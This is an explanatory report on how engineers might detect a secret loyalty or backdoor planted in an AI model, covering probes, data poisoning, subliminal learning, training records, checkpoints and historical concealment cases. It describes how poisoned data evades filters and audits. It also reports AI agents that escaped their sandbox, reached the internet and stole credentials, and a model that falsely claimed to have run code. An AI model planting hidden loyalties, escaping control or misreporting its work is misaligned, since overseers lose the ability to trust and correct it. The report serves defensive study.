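A real secret loyalty might also be a narrow fine-tune. Someone who wanted to change a nearly finished model quickly, with few colleagues involved, might add a short round of training near the end. Minder and colleagues tested a similar case by comparing models trained on false facts with versions from before any chat training, so the difference included all the ordinary post-training as well. The AI investigator did about as well as before, which suggests that in those models a small amount of late, narrow training still stood out from the ordinary post-training.

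This is somewhat reassuring, because an installer would otherwise have good reason to tamper late, when less training remains to undo the change. But the test covered only five false facts in two small models. An installer with more time could also dilute the loyal examples with ordinary conversations, as Lamerton and Roger did.

The tools can work despite dilution. Ordinary chat made up 90% of the training data for the models with hidden words, and the oracle still found some of the words. Kane and colleagues also had success with two faults that arose in ordinary training, without anyone planting them. Google's Gemma 3 tended to sound distressed after repeated failures, and a Qwen model had a habit of claiming to have run code when it hadn't. When the researchers let 5% of the adjustable numbers change, the Qwen model reached 64% of the score it got when all of them could change. For two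 behaviours it wasn't known to have, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. But the researchers knew about the Gemma and Qwen faults in advance.

### Who could use these tools?

A product engineer with only a chat window couldn't use any of these tools. The last column of the table is a guess based on the access different jobs usually have.

| Tool | What it needs | Main difficulty with a loyalty | Who could probably use it |
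|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear probe** | Activations, and contrasting examples to fit it | It reacts only while the loyalty is active | Interpretability researchers, and monitoring staff once someone has built it |
| **Sparse autoencoder** | Activations, and a lot of computing to train it | A feature for the principal may be mere recognition | Interpretability researchers |
| **Activation comparison** | Activations from the model and from a trusted earlier checkpoint | It also finds new knowledge, and broad training hides the traces | Interpretability researchers with access to old checkpoints |
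| **Activation oracle** | Activations, and the original model to train the oracle on | It guesses, and may only repeat the prompt | Interpretability researchers, and perhaps other staff through a simple interface |
| **Trigger scanner** | The model's files | It looks mainly for fixed phrases | Security staff or researchers with permission to run the files |
| **Limited-parameter fine-tuning** | Permission to retrain copies, and examples of the suspected behaviour | It needs a suspect, and doesn't say when the loyalty appears | Post-training researchers |

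Companies could widen some of this access without sharing the weights. Kane and colleagues point out that OpenAI and others already let customers fine-tune models through an online service, and that a company could modify such a service to run their test. An oracle would also suit non-specialists, since they can question it in plain English.

The comparison with an earlier checkpoint is the hardest to arrange, because it works only if that checkpoint doesn't have the loyalty. If it does, subtracting one set of activations from the other would remove much of the evidence. An engineer would need to know who had kept the checkpoint and whether anyone could have replaced it.

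These tools are also not a standard part of companies' pre-release audits. Kane and colleagues, citing 2026 documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, write that such audits typically involve prompting the model and observing its response. There may be exceptions, and Anthropic at least has staff who could examine a model's internals, since some of its researchers ran the oracle experiments on Claude Haiku 3.5. But an engineer can't infer from a passed audit that anyone has looked inside the model for a loyalty.

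## Would reading the training data reveal it?

Reading the training data would probably reveal a loyalty trained in with blatant examples if they made up a noticeable share of the data. It would be much less likely to reveal one that depended on a few documents among millions, or on examples that look innocent. Some kinds of training leave nothing suspicious in the text.

### A screen that worked

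The most encouraging result comes from the experiment with models loyal to one politician, A. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger mixed their planted conversations with real ones between users and a chatbot, in three proportions. They took 100 conversations at random from each mix and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each was as training data.

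| Planted share of the mix | Conversations with the top score | Planted conversations among them |
|---|---|---|
| **12.5%** | 7 | 5 |
| **6.25%** | 5 | 3 |
| **3.125%** | 3 | 1 |

The monitor's instructions didn't mention loyalties, politicians or A. Auditors who questioned the finished models with equally little information never found the loyalty. An engineer who suspects nobody in particular might therefore do better to start with the training data, if she can access it. Lamerton and Roger point out that even in the most diluted mix, one flagged conversation would be enough to start an investigation.

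These counts are very small. With one planted conversation out of three, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The planted data were also easy to object to because they included an assistant encouraging violence. The same monitor would probably give its lowest score to a summary that left out one damaging paragraph about Garrow, the invented chief executive. Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated training data might evade this kind of screening entirely.

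### What rarity does

In each mix, the monitor gave its top score to two ordinary conversations, a false alarm rate of roughly 2%. That hardly matters when one conversation in eight is planted, but if only one in a million were, the monitor would raise about 20,000 false alarms for each planted conversation. Reading them at a minute each would take an engineer about eight weeks of full-time work. She might still find nothing, because the monitor gave its top score to only about 40% of the planted conversations.

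The 2% comes from only six false alarms, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 5%. The rate also depends heavily on the monitor. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested an AI judge that looked for suspicious themes without knowing what was wrong, and it wrongly flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. When they told the judge exactly what to look for in a different dataset, it caught every planted example and wrongly flagged only 0.07% of the others. At that rate, a million conversations would produce about 700 false alarms, which one engineer could read in two days, but she would need to know what to tell the judge to look for.

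She can also look for patterns among the flagged conversations instead of judging each one separately. Suppose a company has ten million post-training examples, and 60,000 of them were planted to make the model loyal to Garrow. Lamerton and Roger's monitor would flag about 24,000 of the planted examples, along with 199,000 false alarms. About one in nine flagged examples would be planted, so she would probably see several in an afternoon. If she sorted the flagged examples by who benefits, Garrow's name should stand out. This works only if the loyalty takes many examples to install and the monitor flags them as odd.

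### How many documents does it take?

A simple backdoor takes surprisingly few poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The backdoor didn't work with 100 documents, but 250 were enough in models of every size, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

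For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the other documents were about as long, roughly one in 620,000 was planted. A data engineer who read 1,000 documents at random would have had about a 0.2% chance of seeing one, and would have needed to read nearly 1.9 million for a 95% chance.

But a loyalty is much more complicated than producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues tested only a narrow set of backdoors and leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. They also didn't test whether these backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

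A comparison by Lamerton and Roger suggests that a loyalty needs more training data than a fixed response to a fixed phrase. A model trained to answer one phrase with a set sentence praising A did so every time after about 900 examples. Under the same conditions, the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 to appear 70% of the time. This was a single comparison on a seven-billion-parameter model, and a frontier model might need fewer examples. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from planted data faster.

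Banerjee and Aarne are pessimistic about filtering out planted text. They imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that removes 99.9% of planted text. An attacker who needed 250 documents to get through would have to plant about 250,000, only 0.00029% of the data.

That is a bigger problem for a company that wants to keep the model clean than for staff who only want to know whether something is wrong. The filter would have caught almost all of the 250,000 planted documents. Suppose it also removed 0.1% of ordinary documents of the same length. About one in 350 of the discarded documents would be planted, and an engineer could read that many in a day or so. She would still have to recognise the planted one, and someone would have to keep the discarded documents and let her see them.

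Outsiders have already got text past at least one company's screening. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1. Users could then get around the model's safeguards.

### When a preference travels through unrelated text

All these calculations assume that a reader would recognise a planted example. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a reader might not, because of an effect they called subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes a version of the experiment. A "teacher" model that prefers a particular animal writes sequences of numbers. The researchers discard anything that isn't a properly formatted sequence, then train a "student" model on the rest. The student comes to prefer the same animal, even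 though a person reading the training data would see only numbers.

The effect is strongest when the teacher and student start as the same model. Tang and colleagues found that in one family of small models, 97% of such students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and their chance of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the teacher and student came from different families, only 14% of students exceeded everyone in the comparison group, and the typical rise among them was 2.5 points.

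This limit doesn't protect companies much, because they increasingly train models on text written by other models, often ones they built themselves. If an older internal model favoured Garrow, it could pass on that preference through documents that never mention him. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model produced each piece of synthetic data.

Subliminal learning also requires a lot of data. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that the effect grows with dataset size, and that repeating a small set works much less well. Someone relying on number sequences would therefore need far more than 250 documents.

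Until recently, there was also little an engineer could do to detect the effect in a dataset. In June 2026 Banerjee and Aarne knew of no method for it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, have since described one, called SALVE. It looks for the instruction that would make an ordinary model most likely to write the data in question:

1. It keeps the model fixed and adjusts a block of numbers in the place where the system prompt normally goes, until the model predicts the dataset as well as possible.
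2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, so that the model puts those numbers into words.
3. It builds up the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

Hu and colleagues tried this on datasets of 10,000 number sequences. SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. For one dataset, it recovered a prompt describing an assistant "with a profound love for cats". Seven standard methods for finding prompts never identified the animal.

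An engineer could use SALVE without suspecting anyone, so it might reveal Garrow's name to her from data in which nobody could see it. However, these tests involved strong preferences for common animals in a small model. The teacher usually got its preference from a written instruction, which is what SALVE is designed to reconstruct, and SALVE was less reliable when the researchers had altered the teacher's activations instead. The engineer would also need the dataset and a copy of the model that she could run with altered inputs, so probably only researchers could use SALVE.

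### When the judge knows and still can't tell

Phantom Transfer is a version of subliminal learning that uses ordinary questions and answers. Draganov and colleagues had a teacher model adopt a positive view of a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and write short answers to about 52,000 general requests. They then removed every answer in which software detected a trace of the target. The remaining data looked like training in how to be brief. In one example, the request is to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the answer is "59°".

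Models from several other families picked up the preference anyway. After training on the Reagan data, GPT-4.1 named him as its favourite in about 80% of answers. Draganov and colleagues then told an AI judge the target and how the data was made, and asked it to remove suspicious examples. It removed 2.3% of the examples, and the rate fell only to 64%. Having another model reword every answer reduced the rate to 60%. None of the 11 defences they tried worked consistently, though a classifier trained on real planted examples stopped the transfer for one of four targets.

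Draganov and colleagues didn't formally test whether human readers would notice anything. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) claims that neither people nor frontier models can effectively spot such signals in training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) says that existing methods for preventing subliminal learning require knowing which trait to prevent.

These experiments don't show that anyone could make a frontier model loyal this way. In the main experiments, planted examples made up the entire dataset. The effect also depended on their share, so a set with 2,000 planted examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for simple backdoors. This dependence on share suggests that a large, varied training set would dilute the effect. The researchers also measured only whether the model named the target as a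 favourite, which is a much milder behaviour than tilting a board vote.

The target's fame may matter too. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn in pretraining to associate subtle habits of wording with particular people and places. In that case, the method may work for Garrow if he is famous, but not for an obscure investor.

Testing the finished model sometimes revealed a preference that was hidden in the training data. When the researchers asked simple questions, such as what the model's favourite thing was, an AI judge flagged a problem in every answer from a model that favoured Reagan, compared with 30% of answers from a clean model. Such questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a particular cue.

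An engineer might also learn more from how someone made the data than from the data itself. Phantom Transfer instructed its teacher in plain English to feel positive about the target. Anyone who found those instructions would have understood the dataset at once, even though the judge couldn't. But if the teacher had acquired the preference in training, as some of Cloud and colleagues' teachers did, there would have been no such instruction to find.

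### Facts that are harmless one at a time

A model can also combine training examples to reach a conclusion that no single example contains. Draganov and colleagues describe work from 2025 in which Betley and colleagues trained models on facts about Hitler, and the models took on a Hitler persona. Betley and colleagues call a backdoor that arises this way an inductive backdoor. A reviewer who saw one of the examples alone would have little reason to remove it.

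This method is easier to detect than Phantom Transfer, at least for someone who knows about it. When Draganov and colleagues described the method to their judge, the judge caught all the planted examples in two of Betley and colleagues' datasets, one about Hitler and one about Israeli dishes. A simpler check for unusual words caught all the planted examples in the Hitler dataset but none in the Israeli dishes dataset.

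A data engineer would therefore do better to look for what the documents in a collection have in common than to check whether each one is acceptable. Suppose she finds 3,000 short biographical facts about Garrow in a dataset meant to teach good manners. None is objectionable, but they have no obvious reason to be there. However, a model that can imitate Garrow isn't necessarily loyal to him, and these experiments didn't test for loyalty.

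### When the signal is in the scores

In reinforcement learning, much of the text comes from the model itself. The model writes several answers to a request, and a person, a program or another model grades them. Suppose it writes two fair summaries of a critical article about Garrow, one slightly gentler than the other. If the grader gives the gentler one 0.64 and the other 0.58, and makes similar choices thousands of times, the model will learn to be gentle with him. Someone who read only the requests and answers would find nothing wrong.

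*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) observes that post-training still mostly optimises a single score that combines many aims, so practitioners have little idea what models will learn from their data. Models can learn to flatter users this way without anyone intending it. The paper proposes using interpretability tools before training to identify which concepts distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones. If "protects Garrow" were one of those concepts, an engineer could see it in a list.

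Tang and colleagues showed that a teacher model can pass its preference for an animal to a student model through probabilities alone. The student wrote its own continuations of ordinary texts, and the researchers removed any that mentioned the animal. The teacher supplied only the probability it would have given to each possible next word, and the researchers trained the student to move its own probabilities towards these. The student still picked up the preference, and a few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, gave about 90% of the effect of 20,000. When the researchers left the names of animals out of the calculation, the effect shrank sharply but didn't quite disappear. The models were very small, but Tang and colleagues note that companies increasingly use this kind of training.

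Written principles raise a similar difficulty. A company may give its grader a document describing how the model should behave, and one sentence in it can affect millions of scores without appearing in any training example. An instruction like "Be especially careful not to repeat unproven claims about company leaders" sounds responsible, but it would also help Garrow. Anyone with the version the grader actually uses can easily read that sentence, but a published version might leave it out.

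Graders may be easier to test than the models they train. An engineer could take 500 summaries of critical articles, make copies that replace Garrow with Ellery, the invented head of a similar company, and have the grader score both sets. Because the grader returns a number, a small but consistent difference should be easier to measure than a slight change in how a model writes. The engineer would need permission to use the grader, and many employees probably don't know which grader scored which part of the training.

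### Who reads the data, and is it the data the model learned from?

Companies publish little about who reads training data. People can read only a tiny sample of pretraining data, so they rely mostly on programs to check it. Post-training datasets are much smaller, and the researchers who build one presumably read a fair number of its examples. But researchers mostly read their own datasets, to see whether the examples train the intended behavior, and Anthropic no longer routinely samples its post-training data as a whole.

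Some of the people who know the data best don't work for the company. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often produce fine-tuning data. A contractor who had to rewrite 200 summaries to be kinder to Garrow would notice, but might assume the client had a good reason, and probably wouldn't know anyone at the company to ask.

Secrecy about the filters can also mean that fewer people are able to notice a problem. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the filtering work between teams so that no insider can learn how to get past all the filters. They acknowledge that this concentrates power among the few people who understand the whole system, and those people may answer to the executive whom staff should worry about. Their suggestion to add known bad examples to the data would help ordinary staff more, because if the filters miss those examples, someone may have tampered with the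 filters.

Even a careful reader may miss poisoned data, because the data can change after they inspect it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes how outsiders can exploit this. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and change the content before a company downloads it. The attack needs no inside access, and a person who checked the original page would have seen nothing wrong.

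An insider could do the same thing more easily by replacing a file after the review. Periodic checks of the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, would reveal the replacement unless the insider could also alter the record of the original fingerprint. Even if the files are unchanged, a training run can use some examples once and others many times. The engineer might think forty flattering articles about Garrow were too few to matter, not knowing that the model was trained on each of them 500 times. She would need the records of the training run as well as the data to find that out.

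## Would training records and saved model versions give it away?

Training records could show that someone had added a step to a model's training, when it happened and whose account ran it. The records alone would rarely show that the step had made the model loyal to anyone, because companies add such steps all the time. A suspect who runs the company may also decide who can read the records and how long to keep them.

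### What a training run leaves behind

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on verifying rules about large training runs, uses the term "training transcript" for a run's data, its settings and the snapshots of the weights saved during training. A company also has ordinary business records, such as records of who approved what.

Suppose someone adds a short round of fine-tuning to make a nearly finished model loyal to Garrow, the fictional chief executive. The table shows what this would change in each kind of record. Companies publish little about which records they keep, so the entries are guesses based on how training generally works.

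| Record | What the added step would change | Why it might look routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Code changes** | A few new lines would tell the training software to run another stage or load another dataset. | Engineers change these settings constantly, and AI now writes many of the changes. |
| **Data manifest**, the list of files used in each stage | It would gain a file, or an existing file would change. | Teams add data late to fix complaints from testers. |
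| **Job and compute records** | There would be one more job, with the account that started it and the files it read and wrote. | The job would be tiny compared with many others. |
| **Loss curves**, graphs of how badly the model predicts its training text | There would be a short extra curve, or a bump in an existing one. | Any new kind of data can cause a bump. |
| **Checkpoints** | There would be another saved version between two expected ones. | Researchers save many versions and discard most of them. |
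| **Approvals** | Someone would have asked for access to the weights and given a reason. | "Tone fixes before launch" is a common sort of reason. |

The loss curves are probably the least useful of these. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* measured how much the loyal models' predictions differed from the originals' on ordinary conversations, with zero meaning identical. The difference was less than 0.006 for the main loyal models and 0.02 to 0.024 for those trained on diluted data, so a graph of performance on such conversations would hardly have changed.

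An engineer could learn more by starting from the released model and working backwards. She would find the job that produced it, then the checkpoint and dataset that job used, then the job that produced that checkpoint, and so on back to pretraining. Each step should have an owner, a dataset and a reason. A step called "summary tone fixes" that ran two weeks before release with a manager's approval would give her a specific dataset to inspect, even though nothing about the step is obviously wrong. A checkpoint that no recorded job produced would be more suspicious, although crashed jobs and manual repairs can also leave gaps.

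Dates in the manifest could also help identify data generated midway through training. Forethought suggests that companies be especially careful with such data, adding it only after tracking and vetting its origin. An attacker with access to the half-trained model might use that model to create innocent-looking examples.

### How much computing a loyalty would use

Staff who watch how the company uses its computing power might notice a large training run with no obvious purpose. But installing a loyalty may not take a large run. Lamerton and Roger trained their models on 60,237 conversations, using each about 1.35 times. A comparison with a frontier run needs some assumptions:

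- An average conversation is 2,000 tokens long.
- The frontier model learned from 100 trillion tokens in pretraining, which took 100 days on the whole computing cluster.
- The loyalty goes into that same model and takes about as many examples as it did in the experiment.

The computing needed for training is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. The number of parameters is the same for both runs, so only the tokens matter:

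(60,237 × 1.35 × 2,000) / 100 trillion ≈ 0.0000016

| Training | Conversations processed | Share of the pretraining run | Time on the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **As in the experiment** | 81,000 | 1 part in 615,000 | 14 seconds |
| **Planted examples diluted to 3.125%, as in a later version** | 1.5 million | 1 part in 33,000 | 4 minutes |
| **A hundred times the first row** | 8.1 million | 1 part in 6,100 | 23 minutes |

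The first job would take about four hours on a thousandth of the cluster. A frontier model might need far more or fewer examples than these small models did, but even the job in the last row would be easy to overlook in a monthly total. The job record matters because it connects one file to another, not because it shows how much computing was used.

### What hashes and signatures prove

A file's digital fingerprint is called a cryptographic hash. Changing one of the billions of numbers in a saved model changes its hash completely. A person or machine signs a file by applying a secret key to its hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the file and whether it has changed since.

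Suppose a company tests a checkpoint and signs it on Monday. On Wednesday, someone fine-tunes it to favour Garrow and deploys the new version. The deployed file no longer matches the signed one, and an engineer can see this without understanding the weights.

Now suppose the fine-tuning happened on the Friday before. The model the company tested and signed was already loyal, so every later check of the signature will succeed. The signature proves only that the file hasn't changed since Monday.

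A mismatch can also have a harmless cause. Companies often convert weights to a more compact format before release, which changes the hash. To check for this, the engineer would have to repeat the conversion on the signed file and compare the result with the released weights.

### Proving which data produced a model

A company could give an auditor a data manifest that leaves out the loyal examples. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, devised tests for catching a false training history. They assume that the auditor receives the claimed data, the code and the checkpoints. Repeating the whole run would cost too much, and small variations in hardware mean that even an honest repeat doesn't end with exactly the same weights. They therefore combine several cheaper checks:

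1. Before training, the company computes a hash of every piece of data and uses the hashes to set the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character would produce a completely different order. This makes it very hard to invent a cleaner dataset afterwards and claim that it produced the same model.
2. The auditor looks for signs of recent memorisation. A model does unusually well on text it has just trained on, so for each sampled text she calculates: memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on this text. If the history is true, the score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that text.
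3. She measures how far the weights moved between each pair of checkpoints and looks for unusual jumps.
4. She retrains the model over a suspicious stretch, starting from the earlier checkpoint, and sees whether the result lands close to the later one.

The first two checks take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training run if the auditor samples 1% of the data, not counting any retraining.

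Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They divided its training into 18 stretches and secretly added data to one of them. The memorisation test missed the addition, because an auditor can't test for text she doesn't have. But the weights had changed by a suspicious amount, and retraining exposed the addition even when it made up only 5% of that stretch and was a different kind of text.

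The data used to plant a loyalty could be a much smaller addition. If the frontier run in the earlier example saved 1,000 checkpoints, the planted conversations would make up only 0.16% of the data between two consecutive checkpoints. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses modest additions confined to a few stretches of training and can't yet detect inserted backdoors. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where nobody can fix the data in advance.

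An undeclared round of fine-tuning after the last declared checkpoint should be easier to catch, because no declared data would explain the change in the weights. Fine-tuning is also short enough for an auditor to repeat in full. But if whoever installs the loyalty declares the data, the training record is accurate and passes the audit, so someone has to read the data to learn what it taught the model.

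### Comparing saved versions

People can also insert a backdoor by editing weights directly, without any training data. Microsoft researchers demonstrated one, called Lazarus. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that advanced AI agents could spot the abnormal weights when researchers asked them to look. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He explained that reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the unmodified originals. Microsoft advises organisations to compare every checkpoint with the model it supposedly came from, before deployment and after each update.

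It isn't clear how well Microsoft's scan works in practice. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. He adds that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the scan would catch an attacker who had planned for it.

A trained loyalty would probably be harder to find this way than a direct edit. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, and fine-tuning for a loyalty presumably would too. Comparing the weights would show that the model had changed between two dates, but not whether the change had anything to do with Garrow. The engineer would learn more by comparing the two versions' activations, or their answers to matched requests.

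Old checkpoints are especially useful once she has a test that reveals the favouritism. Suppose the newest of 64 saved versions favours Garrow over Ellery, the invented head of a similar company, and the model from before post-training doesn't. She tests the version in the middle, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. After six tests she knows which version first showed the favouritism, and she should be able to find out from the job records who made it and with what data. This assumes the favouritism stayed once it appeared.

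Comparing saved versions of a model also assumes that the old versions are genuine. Someone could have replaced a file labelled "before post-training" with a version that already had the secret loyalty. A hash recorded on the day the company saved the file would expose the replacement, unless the same person could also change the hash. The company may also have deleted the version an engineer needs. Checkpoints take up a lot of storage, so deleting old ones is routine.

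### When the suspect controls the records

Garrow probably couldn't edit a data manifest or a job log himself, but he could give orders to people who can. He may not need to falsify anything, because he could restrict a project's records for security reasons, have lawyers declare them confidential or shorten how long the company keeps them. Each of these can be a reasonable decision, and an engineer who asked for the records might get a polite refusal.

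If his office gave her a complete and innocent-looking history, it would be worth little unless she could check it against something outside his control. Missing records would be a reason to ask questions, but not strong evidence against him, because companies also lose records for ordinary reasons.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and auditable records of what data a company used and where it came from. Such logs would make it hard for Garrow to alter the record later. They wouldn't help if the step was never logged or if nobody independent could read the logs.

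Choi and colleagues suggest that a company might give an auditor only hashes of its data and weights, and keep the full files on a secure cluster that both sides trust. If an outsider had held the hashes since training, Garrow couldn't swap in a false file without the outsider noticing, but he could still refuse to produce the true one.

Computer chips could keep a record that depends less on the company's staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the model in their memory, or a hash of it, ideally signed by the chip. An investigator could then check a claimed history against the snapshots. It estimated in 2025 that this method was one to five years away. Even then, a job as short as the one in the earlier example might finish between two snapshots.

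### Does anyone read the records?

In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accused an intern of sabotaging the training of its models. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company claims the intern, a doctoral student surnamed Tian, tampered with a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. ByteDance dismissed him in August and later sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). It said official projects were unaffected.

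According to People Matters' *ByteDance sues intern for $1M over AI sabotage*, ByteDance alleges that Tian altered colleagues' model weights, attended their meetings to diagnose the problem, and used what he heard to refine the sabotage. He repeatedly denied wrongdoing during its investigation. Some of the public detail is second-hand. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) attributes the allegation of code manipulation to an internal memo cited by a Chinese legal newspaper.

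ByteDance says disruptions to training prompted the internal review that led to Tian. A routine check of code changes or job logs doesn't seem to have exposed him. Sabotage makes training fail, which gives colleagues a reason to look at the records, whereas a model with a secret loyalty would seem to be working well. Tian also allegedly followed the investigation by sitting in on meetings, and a suspect who was chief executive could do so more easily by asking for a progress report.

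In 2026, OpenAI's staff read some of the company's records but took weeks to understand them. During cybersecurity tests that July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates.

| Date | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
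| **Around May 26** | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. | Agents continued to use the message board. |
| **June 27** | A security tool detected a scan of the internal network. | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and the message board. On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test. |
| **July 5** | An alert followed the crash of a software service. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. | OpenAI took that installation offline and made some fixes. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. |
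| **July 19** | A security tool detected unusual account activity. | The next day, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. |

The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server.

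OpenAI therefore made the connection a week after the attack ended and 23 days after the June alert. It acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The responders in June knew about the message board, but in early July it wasn't apparent to the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents. Like the three employees who each saw one trace of Garrow's loyalty, people saw the signs but explained each one separately. OpenAI needed another company's records to confirm what had happened.

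These agents were also much easier to notice than someone installing a loyalty would be, because they scanned a network and crashed a service. An authorised employee who ran one more fine-tuning job would not set off alarms for network scanning or a service crash.

Intruders can also threaten the monitoring systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents were able to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for sensors in its security-monitoring tool. Investigators who rely on a log need to know which people or software could have interfered with it.

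The clean-up showed how hard it can be to keep track of a model's saved versions, or checkpoints. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models involved, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. But it later found another, little-used checkpoint from the same family, which it shut down on July 29. It also moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original research locations.

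The lockdown was sensible, since the models had just attacked another company, but it presumably also left fewer employees able to examine them. OpenAI did let in outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days on site. If Garrow's engineers began to suspect their model, he could order the same lockdown for the same stated reason, and he would not have to let any outsiders in.

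## What happened when other companies hid a function from their own engineers?

In three well-documented cases, engineers noticed signs of a hidden function well before anyone exposed it, but this rarely stopped it. Crypto AG, a Swiss firm, sold weakened cipher machines for its secret owners. Volkswagen sold cars that cheated on emissions tests. A contributor planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression program that many Linux systems depend on. XZ Utils is a volunteer project, not a company, but the case shows how an ordinary engineer can find something nobody told him to look for.

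### Crypto AG

Crypto AG made machines that more than 120 countries used to encrypt messages. *'The intelligence coup of the century'* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post article, revealed that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company. The article, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, draws on internal histories from both agencies and on interviews with former employees. The histories are unusually detailed, but they were written from the owners' perspective.

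The Crypto Museum dates the joint ownership from June 1970 and the CIA's sole ownership from June 1994. The rigging had begun by 1967, when Crypto released a machine whose inner workings came entirely from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency. Friendly governments got secure machines, while others got versions that the NSA could sometimes break in seconds instead of months.

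The agencies set up a board, and only one of its members knew of the CIA's involvement. Later chief executives knew too, but nearly all of the staff, more than 250 people by the mid-1970s, did not. Executives often let engineers believe that the algorithms came from Siemens, a German firm that advised the company.

The engineers could still examine those algorithms, and they kept finding weaknesses that managers wouldn't let them fix. Juerg Spoerndli, who said the algorithms "always looked fishy", tested several devices with Mengia Caflisch. They concluded they could break one code by comparing just 100 encrypted characters with the original text.

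Another engineer, Peter Frutiger, had long suspected that the company was working with German intelligence. He made several trips to Damascus to deal with Syrian complaints about the machines, and apparently fixed their weaknesses without permission. The NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's messages, and in 1977 the chief executive, Heinz Wagner, fired Frutiger. The CIA was furious, because it would have preferred to keep him on the payroll so that he stayed quiet.

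Caflisch, whom Wagner hired the next year, designed an algorithm that the NSA feared it couldn't break. The algorithm was in 50 machines before executives noticed and put the weak one back. "Not all questions appeared to be welcome," she recalled. She left in 1995, partly because of her doubts. Spoerndli stayed for 16 years and now regrets the excuses he made to himself.

Wagner once told a few researchers that Crypto "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took this to mean that the German government restricted the company's technology. They seem to have asked fewer questions after this partial explanation, even though they had found the flaws themselves.

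The secret began to come out because Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Buehler, in 1992. Buehler knew nothing about the rigging, but he came home suspicious after nine months and started talking to journalists. In 1994 he and Frutiger appeared in a Swiss television report, which concealed Frutiger's identity. At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but the company's new chief executive denied the claims on television, and the operation continued. The full story emerged in 2020, 53 years after the first rigged electronic machine.

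### Volkswagen

Volkswagen didn't hide its emissions software from the engineers who built it. The best source on who knew is the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, in which the company pleaded guilty and accepted a detailed statement of facts. The statement identifies supervisors only by letter and covers only those below the management board, so it doesn't show what the board knew.

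The software was in about 585,000 diesel vehicles sold in the United States from 2009 to 2015. When it detected the standard laboratory test, it kept emissions of nitrogen oxides within the legal limit. On the road it let them rise, sometimes to 35 times the limit.

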